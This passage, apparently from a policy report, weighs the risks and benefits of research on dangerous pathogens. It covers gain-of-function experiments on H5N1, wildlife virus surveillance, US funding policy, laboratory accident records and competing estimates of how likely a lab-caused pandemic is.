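Robert Redfield, who directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from 2018 to 2021, also criticises risky research. Redfield (2024) told the Senate that research meant to anticipate viruses had released the one that causes COVID-19, a claim that remains disputed. In July 2026 Redfield and Robert Moffit of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed a wider programme in *Preparing Now for the Next Deadly Pandemic*.

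Moffit and Redfield are most concerned about engineered biological weapons, and want tougher controls on gain-of-function research in the United States and abroad. They support the Risky Research Review Act, a bill from a Republican and a Democratic senator that would create an independent board of scientists and security experts with the final say on federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in 2025, but it has since stalled. Moffit and Redfield do not trust officials to police their own grants, and complain that the government missed deadlines in the 2025 executive order. Their article does not mention the new funding policy, which the government had approved ten days earlier.

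Moffit and Redfield also say that stronger oversight is "not enough". They want a programme for antiviral drugs and antibody treatments modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. This would address a real gap, since treatments are much further behind than vaccines in the 100 Days Mission. But speed is only part of the problem, as their own example shows. The first COVID-19 antibody treatment received emergency authorisation in November 2020, but it often failed to reach older patients in rural and minority communities, and it became useless once the virus mutated. Moffit and Redfield would also reform the CDC, giving it better data systems and a clear duty to lead on infectious disease while other agencies take over its remaining work.

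Their programme is therefore closer to Inglesby's than to the NIH leaders'. Redfield and Bhattacharya both suspect that research caused COVID-19, but Redfield concludes that the country needs more medical countermeasures, while Bhattacharya doubts that countermeasures prepared in advance will work.

### Whether limits would move the work abroad

Strict rules in one country could push experiments into countries with weaker rules. In the worst case, a ban could increase the total risk. If a ban stopped ten equally risky projects but four restarted in laboratories with three times the accident rate, those four would carry as much risk as twelve of the original projects.

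During the 2014 funding pause, Lipsitch argued in Scientific American that the United States is a major funder of this research and that other countries would be watching its decision. American money also gives the government influence abroad. The July 2026 policy applies to federally funded work in other countries, which makes it harder for an American agency to pay for an experiment overseas that it could not support at home.

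Lipsitch and Galvani add that doing the work in a well-run American laboratory can spread the risk, because publishing the results makes the work easier for less regulated laboratories to repeat. Lipsitch and Inglesby also expected more scientists around the world to take up these experiments after seeing the recognition that earlier ones had brought. If these arguments are right, a country that stops doing such experiments could reduce the number done elsewhere.

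These replies are plausible for research that follows an American lead, but less so for a government that wants the results for its own reasons. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that national limits would not be enough and called for common international rules. They wanted each country to have the right to know whether others were doing such work and how safely. They wrote that in 2014 a government usually learned of such work only when the results appeared in a scientific journal.

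## The case for pathogen research as preparedness, and how it holds up

Lipsitch and Inglesby want to stop a small number of experiments and leave the rest of infectious disease research alone. Many virologists doubt that officials can clearly separate those experiments from other research, and some think the experiments are worth the risk. Vaccines, treatments and early warnings all depend on knowing how dangerous pathogens behave, so these scientists would rather make laboratories safer than ban the work. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the July 2026 policy covers broad categories of research, and that ending them would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

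The administration says the development of vaccines, treatments and tests can continue under the policy. The dispute is therefore mostly about earlier research, which may or may not lead to such products years later.

### What researchers hope to learn

Wendy Barclay, a professor of infectious disease at Imperial College London, explains in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research* how laboratory work could give early warning. She points out that some animal viruses may already be able to spread among people, while others would first have to evolve through many steps. If scientists can identify those steps, health authorities can look for them in the viruses they sample and act before a virus completes them.

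Barclay's example is the H5N1 bird flu found in dairy cows in 2024. Research at Imperial showed how the strain had adapted to copy itself in mammal cells, which brought it closer to infecting people easily. But the virus had also adapted to the cow's udder, and according to Barclay those changes made it less likely to spread through the air. This laboratory work helped to show how worried a health ministry should be about the virus, whereas surveillance alone would have shown only that it was in cattle.

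Angela Rasmussen argues that when scientists find a new virus in an animal, they cannot tell from its genetic sequence alone whether it could enter a human cell, let alone cause an epidemic, so they have to test it in cells and animals. The 2025 article *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* goes further, arguing that because pandemics come from viruses that evolve, researchers must also study viruses that could easily arise from today's strains. It says cautious regulators and public hostility since COVID-19 are deterring them. A minister could accept Rasmussen's argument for testing natural viruses without accepting that anyone should make new ones.

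Defenders of the research generally accept that it needs strict precautions. Barclay says researchers first study a similar but less dangerous virus, so they know roughly what to expect before they handle the deadly one. They must also tell regulators in advance what they will not do. Barclay also wants countries to agree on common rules, perhaps based on British practice. Jeremy Faust adds that joint projects let American funders see safety standards abroad, which they can no longer do when they cut off foreign laboratories.

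Rasmussen also says that virologists have every reason to be careful, since an accident would probably infect them or their colleagues first. That is a good reason to expect some care, but perhaps not enough, because a researcher would bear only a tiny part of the harm if a virus escaped and killed millions of people. A level of risk that seems acceptable to the researcher may therefore be far too high for everyone else.

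### The bird flu experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed hundreds of people, nearly all of whom had caught it from birds. It rarely spread from person to person, and some scientists thought it would never do so easily. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, tested whether an H5 virus could become able to spread between mammals. Both produced viruses that needed relatively few mutations to spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as substitutes for people.

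The result in ferrets gave governments a reason to take H5N1 seriously as a pandemic threat, although nobody can check whether it also holds for people. Supporters also hoped that if surveillance laboratories knew which mutations to look for, they could raise the alarm when one appeared in a poultry market.

The 2017 review *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?* was sceptical about this second benefit. It concluded that such experiments show how particular genes affect a virus's behaviour in living animals, but that their value for surveillance is uncertain because the results carry over poorly to circulating strains. A mutation that matters in one strain may do little in another, and a virus in nature could gain the same ability through different genetic changes. A watch list drawn from two laboratory viruses could therefore produce false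 alarms and miss a real threat.

Officials do not rely on such a list alone. The CDC scores new flu viruses in animals to decide which to prepare for first, as Jacqueline Katz of the agency described in the National Academies' *Rapid Medical Countermeasure Response to Infectious Diseases* (2016). Experts from several disciplines rate each virus on a number of attributes, and the agency adds up the scores, so even a reliable genetic marker would be only one part of the total.

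The findings may have had some influence on vaccines. Flu scientists who advise the WHO on which strains to prepare vaccines against have said that they took the experiments into account. But this doesn't show that they would have chosen other strains without the experiments, or that their choice will save lives.

Critics accept that the experiments taught scientists something, but say that most of what matters could be learned more safely. The microbiologist David Relman argued this at a 2014 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). Relman said researchers could almost always get the critical knowledge by disabling a virus's functions instead of adding to them, by working with altered strains, or by surveying far more of the viruses already in nature. Relman conceded there might be exceptions and that Kawaoka had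 clearly described some.

Relman's objection was also narrower than many of the rules that governments have written since. He worried about viruses that combine high transmissibility with severe disease, especially if they also resist treatment, but not about deliberately enhancing only one of these properties. At the same workshop, the flu scientist Robert Webster asked whether researchers could predict, without gain-of-function studies, which bird viruses might adapt to people. Three years after the experiments became public, Kawaoka, a leading practitioner of those studies, and Relman, a leading critic, agreed that scientists were only beginning to learn how to make such predictions.

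The experiments answered a real scientific question, but their practical benefits look modest so far. That judgement could change if H5N1 began to spread among people through mutations the two teams had identified.

### Coronavirus research before COVID-19

Coronavirus research is the best evidence that studying dangerous pathogens can save lives. After SARS emerged in 2003, NIH-funded research tested how the immune system responds to each of the virus's four structural proteins. The results pointed to the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, as the target for a vaccine. When MERS appeared in 2012, the NIH funded more vaccine research, including work on an mRNA vaccine. Rasmussen recounts that this earlier research allowed the agency's Vaccine Research Center to begin work on a COVID-19 vaccine on 10 January 2020.

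In *Prototype pathogen approach for pandemic preparedness*, two of the centre's scientists, Graham and Corbett, have since argued for repeating this method with other viruses. Treatments also benefited. Faust notes that the antiviral Paxlovid drew on earlier work, and Pfizer did build on a compound it had designed against SARS.

This research concerned viruses that had already infected people and the proteins that a vaccine or drug could target. It did not depend on making a coronavirus more dangerous to people, so it does little to justify experiments that enhance viruses.

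Other teams studied coronaviruses in bats, and in 2013 researchers found two that resembled the SARS virus more closely than any seen before. Tests showed that both could infect human cells and that SARS antibodies could block them. A later study used an altered virus to assess the threat from another bat strain. The altered virus made mice less ill than the comparison strain did, but SARS antibodies worked poorly against it. Rasmussen considers this an important warning because it suggested that protection against SARS might not extend to related viruses.

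But a warning saves lives only if someone acts on it. In Rasmussen's account, the COVID-19 vaccines came from spike protein research and mRNA technology, and the altered bat virus played no part. Rasmussen also says this virus could not have led to the one that causes COVID-19. If so, the study probably did neither the good nor the harm that people sometimes attribute to this kind of work.

The NIH has already tried separating the two kinds of research within one project. In 2023 it restarted a bat coronavirus grant that it had suspended three years earlier, according to Science's *NIH restarts bat virus grant suspended 3 years ago*. The new version, worth $576,000 a year, left out the original plan's studies of hybrid viruses.

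The separation is harder when testing a vaccine or drug. Researchers often need a laboratory animal that falls ill, and sometimes they must adapt a human virus to infect it. Adapting the virus changes its host range, one of the outcomes listed in the 2025 executive order, even though the virus may be no more dangerous to people. Rasmussen fears that officials who read the order broadly would stop such work. Rasmussen also points out that Memoli, one of the policy's most senior supporters, once tested a "universal" flu vaccine with altered flu viruses, including a reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic strain. A strict reading of the order could have blocked that study.

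Rasmussen also explains why bat coronavirus studies rarely went through the special review that the health department adopted in 2017. The review applied to pathogens that were "likely" to spread widely and cause serious disease in people, and nobody could say that about an unfamiliar bat virus before testing it. Rasmussen acknowledges that some experiments may have unintentionally produced a more dangerous virus. In that case, the review would have begun only after the virus existed.

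Rasmussen's account bears on the argument that existing safeguards are enough. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, told Infection Control Today that officials should identify the specific gap another oversight board would fill before creating one. Rasmussen's account shows such a gap, and the 2026 policy addresses it by also covering unintended results. That change is sensible even if other parts of the policy are too broad.

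### Why the benefits are hard to count

During the 2014 funding pause, the US government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to carry out a formal comparison of risks and benefits, which it completed in 2016. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would cause a global pandemic. Gryphon also examined how the research might help surveillance, medical countermeasures and public health decisions, but this assessment was qualitative and gave no estimate of lives saved to compare with the expected deaths.

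Greene and Casagrande (2022), in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*, explain why the benefits of pathogen research are hard to quantify. These benefits usually take many years to appear and reach some populations before others. They also depend on economic and political events. Asking experts for a judgement in words instead of a number avoids false precision, but it doesn't make the prediction any easier, and outsiders have no good way to check the answer. Experts have disagreed for years about how much gain-of-function research helps develop vaccines and drugs, with no obvious way to settle the question.

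To estimate the risk of an accident, an analyst needs to know how often laboratory workers become infected, how often they infect others and how many people would die in the resulting outbreak. These figures are all uncertain, and the top of Gryphon's range is 50 times the bottom, but analysts can start from records of past accidents and epidemics.

The path to a benefit is longer. The experiment has to succeed, the result has to hold outside the laboratory, someone has to turn it into a product or a decision, a company or government has to pay for it, and a pandemic has to come from a virus to which it applies. If an optimist gives each of these five steps a 1 in 2 chance and a pessimist gives each 1 in 10, the optimist's chance of an eventual benefit is about 3 per cent and the pessimist's is 1 in 100,000. A fivefold difference at each step becomes a difference of more than 3,000-fold overall.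 Both would still have to subtract whatever other scientists would have discovered by safer means.

One way around the problem is to estimate an upper limit on the benefit of the research. Research meant to protect people from H5N1 cannot save more lives than H5N1 would otherwise take. Suppose the virus would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, and an experiment could prevent one in a thousand of them, or 100 a year. If the experiment had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that killed 20 million people, it would cause 200 expected deaths a year and do more harm than good. At a chance of 1 in a million, it would cause only 20, so the benefit would be greater. An upper limit of this kind can rule out some experiments, but it cannot settle the dispute when the estimated benefit and harm are close.

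Greene and Casagrande turn the idea into six yes-or-no questions that reviewers can answer without being experts. The main questions are whether the pathogen already circulates, or soon will, in people or domestic animals, and whether the specific variants under study exist in nature or are likely to evolve. The answers place a project on a five-point scale, from "more certain" benefits to "extremely uncertain" ones. The scale allows for research on one pathogen meant to produce a countermeasure against another, and for altered viruses that could themselves serve as countermeasures. Reviewers would assess scientific merit and the risks of accidents and misuse separately.

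Barclay's example does well by these criteria because H5N1 was already infecting cattle and the researchers wanted to understand changes that had occurred naturally. H5N1 was also circulating at the time of the 2011 experiments, but nobody knew whether the new variants would ever evolve outside a laboratory. The scale therefore supports much of the research that defenders value most, though it gives weaker support to those experiments, which caused the original dispute.

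### Finding the next pandemic virus in advance

Bhattacharya and Memoli object to searching wildlife for viruses that might cause a pandemic. The 2021 paper *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* describes proposals to do this with hundreds of thousands of samples, and warns of accidents and misuse.

To prepare for a pandemic this way, scientists must be able to tell the dangerous viruses from the rest. SpillOver, a public online tool, ranks animal viruses by their risk of infecting people and spreading among them. When its developers published it in 2021, its top 12 viruses had all already infected people, which they presented as validation. But Budeski and Lipsitch (2024), in *Focusing Viral Risk Ranking Tool on Prediction*, found that 8 of the tool's 31 risk factors depended partly or wholly on what happened after a virus reached people, such as whether it had caused a pandemic. That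 information would not be available for a virus newly found in a bat.

Budeski and Lipsitch removed the eight factors and tested the tool again. Given a random pair of viruses, one known to infect people and one not, the full tool scored the human virus higher about 94% of the time. Without the eight factors, that fell to about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The tool therefore still has some predictive value, and even the lower figure may slightly understate it, because some viruses that count as mistakes today may infect people later. Several of the factors that still helped, such as the number of animal species a virus infects and how urban its surroundings are, can be studied without altering a virus. But 73 out of 100 is a weak basis for choosing a handful of viruses from thousands and developing vaccines against them.

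Even correctly identifying a virus that could cause a pandemic might do more harm than good. *Risk-Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification* (Jeyapragasan, 2024), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models the consequences of identifying a single such virus. The model compares the lives saved, because officials could prevent that particular spillover and developers could prepare vaccines and drugs sooner, with the expected deaths from accidental pandemics and deliberate misuse. Jeyapragasan surveyed experts to estimate many of the inputs.

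In the model, identifying the virus could save lives, but the expected deaths from accidents and misuse substantially outnumber the lives saved. Jeyapragasan calls the overall result "strongly negative". But the experts' answers varied widely, especially on how likely misuse would be and whether anyone would pay for countermeasures against a virus that had not yet infected people. Jeyapragasan presents the figures as exploratory.

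The assumption about misuse deserves particular caution because no one has ever deliberately caused a pandemic with a newly identified virus, so there is no record for estimating the chance. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who supervised the thesis, is a prominent critic of this research. He argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people could have access to the information needed to start a pandemic on their own.

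The expected death toll depends heavily on how likely people are to misuse a published virus, as a simple calculation separate from the thesis shows. Suppose 20,000 people could misuse the virus, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly chance of an attack would be about 2 per cent, and if an attack killed 20 million people, the expected toll would be 400,000 deaths a year. If each person's chance were one in 100 million, the toll would be 4,000. Surveys can't establish which figure is closer to the truth. A minister who thinks misuse very unlikely should ask whether the accidents alone outweigh the benefits, rather than simply adopt the thesis's conclusion.

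Esvelt distinguishes between finding viruses and rating how dangerous each one is. Said (2021) reports in *Pandemic virus prediction* that Esvelt accepts that sequencing more viruses would help a little with research on drugs that work against many viruses, but not enough to justify the risk, and that rating each virus would add even less. Said looked at studies that had tested such drugs on animal viruses and concluded that known human viruses would have provided most of the benefit, because they are almost as varied.

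The virus-family approach also reduces the need to find the exact virus in advance. In *Viral Families and Disease X*, Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues (2023) recommend that the United States start with seven families. They think the virus that will cause the next viral pandemic has probably not emerged yet. If so, even a complete catalogue of today's wildlife viruses would not contain it, though it might contain a close relative.

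### The defence of wildlife research

In an earlier article, Lipsitch and Aatresh asked whether the search for new animal viruses identifies potential causes of human outbreaks and speeds up vaccine development, and their findings led them to question its value. In February 2026, Lowen, Runstadler and Lakdawala replied in *The value of virological research in wildlife* that vaccine development is not a sound measure of what virus discovery contributes to preparedness, and that Lipsitch and Aatresh overlook the "profound benefits" of fundamental research.

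The objection has merit, because research on animal viruses can also show which farms or markets expose people to infection, which is useful even if nobody ever makes a vaccine. Rasmussen adds that such studies reveal how viruses evolve and can inform conservation and animal care. The objection applies less well to the MIT thesis, though, because Jeyapragasan's model includes preventing spillover.

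Lipsitch and Inglesby answer the appeal to fundamental research by arguing that other uses of the money would also bring unforeseen benefits. Defenders who reject vaccines as the measure of success need to propose another measure that a programme could fail to meet. They could start by counting the farms or markets that officials changed because of a wildlife study.

### The revived NIH network

The US government has repeatedly started and stopped funding this work. In October 2019 it ended PREDICT, a decade-old programme that had spent about $200 million looking for new animal viruses. After criticism during the pandemic, the NIH launched the Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases in 2020, with about $82 million over five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration restarts disease research after backlash* (2020). Another wildlife programme, DEEP VZN, ended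 in July 2023.

The centres were meant to do more than hunt for viruses. Working with partners in 28 other countries, they were to look for unknown causes of fever in patients, trace pathogens to their animal sources, study the changes that allow those pathogens to infect people, and develop new diagnostic tests (Duke Human Vaccine Institute, *NIAID Establishes Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases*). One centre, led by the University of California, Davis, monitored people, animals and insects at the edges of forests near the Congo and Amazon basins. The NIH judged the network unsafe and terminated it in June 2025. GHTC (2026), a coalition that campaigns for global health research, recorded that this stopped the work.

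Congress then required the NIH to bring the network back for at least another year. The funding was $18.2 million, according to *Congress Forces NIH to Reverse Policy* in The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter hostile to the programme. That is slightly more than the network's original yearly average. An unnamed health department official told the newsletter that the new version would not pay for collecting dangerous pathogens "from places like bat caves in China".

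By October 2026, the NIH's revived network for studying emerging diseases was barred from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers object that the ban conflicts with the programme's mission, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

The researchers are right that the ban removes part of the network's purpose, since one of its original aims was to find the animal sources of disease. The ban also conflicts with Relman's 2014 recommendation to survey nature more widely instead of creating dangerous viruses. But the evidence that broad searches of wildlife lead to useful predictions is weak, and the network can still do valuable work with patients and insects.

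The effect of the ban may depend on whether officials apply it to outbreak investigations. When doctors find an unfamiliar virus in a patient, investigators would want to test nearby animals to find the source and stop further infections. This search is much narrower than sampling bat caves for whatever viruses might be there, and it begins with a disease that is already making people ill. If officials ban it too, they will give up a useful part of outbreak response to avoid the risks of virus hunting.

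## How much pandemic risk comes from laboratories

Virologists and their critics sometimes agree about what an experiment might teach but disagree about whether to do it, because they differ widely on how likely an accident is. Two published estimates of the chance that one laboratory's flu experiments start a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. Before comparing them, the minister needs to know how high the risk of a pandemic would be without any laboratories.

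### The natural baseline

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues produced the earlier figures of 2.5 million expected deaths a year, and a roughly 20 per cent chance in a decade of another pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. Because severe pandemics are too rare for a simple average of past ones to be reliable, they used a method that insurers use for earthquakes and floods.

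The team set a range of plausible values for each factor that shapes an outbreak. A computer picked a value from each range and simulated the spread of the disease through a world with realistic travel, health systems and control measures. The team repeated this to produce 100,000 simulated versions of the next year, most without a large pandemic. The average number of deaths across all the versions is the expected number of deaths for a year. The share of versions in which a pandemic exceeds a given size is the yearly probability of a pandemic that bad.

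Influenza accounts for about 1.6 million of the expected deaths and new coronaviruses for 890,000. The team put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 per cent. That makes the chance of at least one such pandemic in ten years 18 to 26 per cent (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the yearly chance).

In Madhav and colleagues' results, a 2 to 3 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic "as deadly as COVID-19" corresponds to a toll of roughly 20 to 35 million. They give a higher yearly chance, 4.2 per cent, for a pandemic that kills at least 10 million. They also mention the 6.5 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022, but their model counts unreported deaths as well, which probably explains most of the gap between the two tolls.

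The 1.4 per cent of simulated outbreaks that killed more than 50 million people caused 68 per cent of all the deaths. The baseline therefore depends heavily on whether something like the 1918 influenza could happen again. That pandemic killed up to 5 per cent of the world's population, which today would be about 390 million people, or 3.9 million a year averaged over a century. Someone who thinks antibiotics and intensive care rule out such a toll should use a much lower baseline.

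Madhav and colleagues see their figure as a lower bound because they left out mosquito-borne diseases, unknown pathogens, and deaths after a pandemic virus begins circulating permanently. *Global health 2050* (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024) also describes the risk of death from pandemics as exceptionally high, but it is not independent confirmation because Dean Jamison co-wrote both works.

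The model also excludes laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. To include accidents, the team would have needed to know how individual laboratories work in practice. Their figure can therefore be used for natural risk in a comparison, but laboratory risk has to be estimated from accident records and separate calculations.

### The accident record

In 1967 laboratory workers in Germany and Yugoslavia caught an unknown virus from a shipment of infected monkeys. Doctors confirmed 32 cases, seven of them fatal, and the virus was named after Marburg, one of the affected towns. In 1979 a fault in an air-handling system at a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 68 people. Williams and colleagues list both among the events that experts generally accept as biosafety failures.

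The last person known to have died of smallpox, Janet Parker, worked at Birmingham Medical School in England, where researchers kept the virus. She fell ill in 1978, after the disease had stopped spreading naturally, and investigators never established how the virus reached her.

After the SARS epidemic ended in 2003, workers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Only the Beijing infections led to a wider outbreak, with nine cases in 2004. These accidents show that a respiratory virus can escape a modern laboratory through an infected worker, and that such an escape need not cause a pandemic. But SARS was easier to contain than influenza would be, because patients usually became infectious only after they felt ill.

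Many experts attribute the 1977 influenza pandemic to research, because a virus that had been circulating since the 1950s would have mutated far more. It is the only past pandemic that many experts explain this way. Koblentz blamed a vaccine or a vaccine trial, but Williams and colleagues also consider a laboratory accident a leading explanation. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the 2011 bird flu experiments, points out that scientists in 1977 worked with little containment and tested both weakened and ordinary flu strains on people. If a vaccine trial caused the pandemic, it is evidence that research can bring back a vanished virus, but it is a poor guide to how often workers at today's high-containment laboratories become infected.

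Analysts mostly estimate that rate from American records. The United States requires laboratories to report accidents with "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The NIH also collects incident reports from laboratories that do genetic engineering, and its infectious disease institute has published figures for its own BSL-3 laboratories. In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, Lynn Klotz counted the infections in the first two sets of records that nobody had detected or reported at the time, because a worker might carry those home.

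| Records | Infections counted | Time observed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent laboratories, 2004 to 2010 | 4, at BSL-3 | 2,044 laboratory-years | 0.2% per laboratory-year |
| Select agent laboratories, 2003 to 2017 | 10 to 14, undetected or unreported | 4,067 laboratory-years | 0.25 to 0.34% per laboratory-year |
| NIH incident reports, 2004 to 2017 | 13, undetected or unreported | 458 to 812 laboratory-years | 1.6 to 2.8% per laboratory-year |
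| NIH infectious disease institute, 1982 to 2003 | 3 | 634,500 working hours | About 1% per full-time worker-year |

The rates from the NIH reports are five to ten times those from the select agent records. Part of the reason may be that some laboratories began reporting only after a serious accident, so their earlier safe years are missing from the count. Klotz allowed for this in the lower NIH figure by assuming that all 58 laboratories had operated since 2004 without earlier infections. The 13 infections also include four cases of latent tuberculosis, which had not made anyone ill. Klotz could not explain the rest of the difference.

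All the infections that Klotz counted in the select agent records were bacterial infections, such as brucellosis and Q fever, that rarely pass from person to person. An analyst who uses the records to estimate the danger from an airborne flu virus has to assume that workers catch the virus about as often as they catch these bacteria.

### Why the record undercounts

Many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test workers' blood for signs of past infection, and some countries have no working system for reporting accidents. Both gaps make it easier to miss or conceal infections.

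Williams and colleagues conclude that the surviving evidence is skewed towards accidents of medium severity, countries with a tradition of openness, and pathogens with no plausible natural source. The Birmingham smallpox case met all three conditions. By contrast, a technician who caught a common flu strain at work would look like any other flu patient. The skew towards open countries also makes comparisons between countries misleading. For example, the United States appears in so many accident statistics partly because it publishes them.

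Undercounting laboratory infections does not always mean that the risk of a pandemic is higher than it seems. Suppose nine harmless infections go unrecorded for each one on file. The true infection rate is then ten times the recorded rate, but the share of infections that lead to an outbreak is a tenth of the share calculated from the records, so the number of outbreaks is unchanged. Counting a hidden outbreak, however, would raise the estimated risk directly. Most published calculations take the infection rate from the records and the chance of spread from a computer model, so counting any missed infection would raise their estimates.

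### From one infection to expected deaths

The standard way to estimate the expected deaths from a year of work in one laboratory is to multiply four numbers: how often a worker becomes infected, the chance that the worker infects others, the chance that those infections grow into a pandemic, and how many people the pandemic would kill. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied this method in 2014 to research that makes bird flu able to spread between mammals. They combined the second and third numbers into the chance that a single infection leads to global spread.

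Lipsitch and Inglesby used the infection rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year from the select agent records. One simulation had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that an infected worker starts an uncontrolled outbreak, and simpler models gave anything from 5 to 60 per cent. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the wider range and estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

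Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population. H5N1 has killed close to 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. Lipsitch and Inglesby used that death rate as their worst case and 1 per cent for a much weaker version of the virus. Their article gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a slip, because if 24 per cent of 7 billion people were infected and 1 per cent of them died, there would be about 17 million deaths. That number also fits the low end of their final estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of 17 million deaths is 1,700 expected deaths.

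The top of this range is about 700 times the bottom, and most of the difference comes from the assumed death rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons the whole calculation might be too high, including that such work usually takes place in laboratories with stricter containment than an ordinary BSL-3, and that a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. The calculation might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, which dilutes the BSL-3 rate, and because some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

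### Fouchier's estimate

A month later, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier repeated the calculation for the laboratory at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and argued that general accident statistics do not account for that laboratory's precautions.

None of the infections in the select agent records of 2004 to 2010 involved a virus, so Fouchier started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. Staff at Erasmus handle the virus only inside airtight cabinets and work in pairs with animals, and Fouchier assumed that these precautions reduced the risk tenfold. He then cut the estimate by 65 per cent for vaccination, and cut what remained by 80 per cent for prompt antiviral treatment. For the ten people allowed into the facility, the estimate came to less than one infection in a million years.

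Fouchier then lowered his estimate of the chance of onward spread. He assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would shed perhaps a hundredth as much virus. He counted quarantine as another hundredfold reduction, because it would cut the number of people exposed from about 100 to one at most. Finally, he halved the estimate because the virus was adapted to ferrets. The result was less than one escape with onward spread every 33 billion years, a risk he called "negligible".

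| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Approximate difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million | 2,000-fold |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5 to 60% | 0.00025 to 0.003% | 20,000-fold |
| Both together, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion | 40 million-fold |

The largest disagreement is therefore about what happens after a worker becomes infected. Fouchier assumed two reductions of a hundredfold each, and both depend on someone noticing the exposure in time to treat and isolate the worker. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, cite a simulation in which 5 to 15 per cent of escapes went undetected. Unnoticed infections keep their full chance of spreading. If they make up even 5 per cent of the total, treatment and quarantine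 could reduce the average chance at most 20-fold, rather than the 10,000-fold Fouchier assumed, even if they worked perfectly in every other case.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, also objected that the tenfold and hundredfold factors were arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and antivirals together would make a patient five to eight times less infectious, provided both worked against the altered strain. They thought Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because many workers in the accident statistics had already received vaccines or preventive drugs.

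Their statistical point about the missing viral infections is also sound. When an event has not happened in a number of trials, the usual upper limit on its rate is three divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is 0.15 per cent, not much lower than the 0.2 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. Seven years without a recorded viral infection are reassuring, but too few to establish a rate of one in a million.

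Accidents can also bypass a laboratory's precautions. In 2014 the CDC disclosed three incidents, with anthrax, Ebola and H5N1, in which staff sent out material they wrongly believed to be harmless, so the people who received it had no reason to protect themselves. Airtight cabinets do little to prevent mistakes such as mislabelling a sample, and Klotz found that human error caused 67 to 79 per cent of laboratory incidents, depending on the records used.

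Fouchier's objections about the virus itself are stronger. Nobody knows whether a flu strain adapted to ferrets would spread well among people, and the 60 per cent death rate may be too high if doctors miss mild cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby partly accepted the first point but thought it weakened the case for the experiments. If only one in four such strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter, but health officials who used the results to spot threats would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

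Fouchier's estimate for the Erasmus laboratory is much too low for planning, because it allows for almost no error by the staff or in its assumptions. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is probably too high for a laboratory with precautions like those at Erasmus, but a government should care about the risk even if the middle range of that estimate is ten or even a hundred times too high.

### Other estimates

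Klotz and Sylvester considered ten laboratories doing such work for ten years. If each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape over the decade is 18 per cent. They put the chance that an escape leads to a pandemic at 1 to 30 per cent, so the chance of a pandemic over the decade would be roughly 0.2 to 5 per cent.

Their article is better known for a worst case of 27 per cent, which they got by replacing the 0.2 per cent with 2.4 per cent, a figure derived from an official risk assessment of a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. That assessment concerned foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, so it is a doubtful guide to how often workers would carry flu out of a building. Such assessments can also be unreliable. The Department of Homeland Security first estimated a 70 per cent chance of a release from the Kansas laboratory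 over 50 years, then revised it to 0.11 per cent. A National Research Council committee criticised the revision for its overly optimistic assumptions about human error.

Gryphon Scientific estimated that American research has a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing an accidental pandemic each year, which falls between the two sides. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* extended this to a worldwide figure of 0.008 to 0.4 per cent a year, for accidents alone, by assuming that the United States does a quarter of the research. The figure also assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones, which nobody has established. Gryphon estimated that an outbreak from a laboratory strain of ordinary, unaltered flu could kill between 4 million and 80 million people.

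### All the laboratories together

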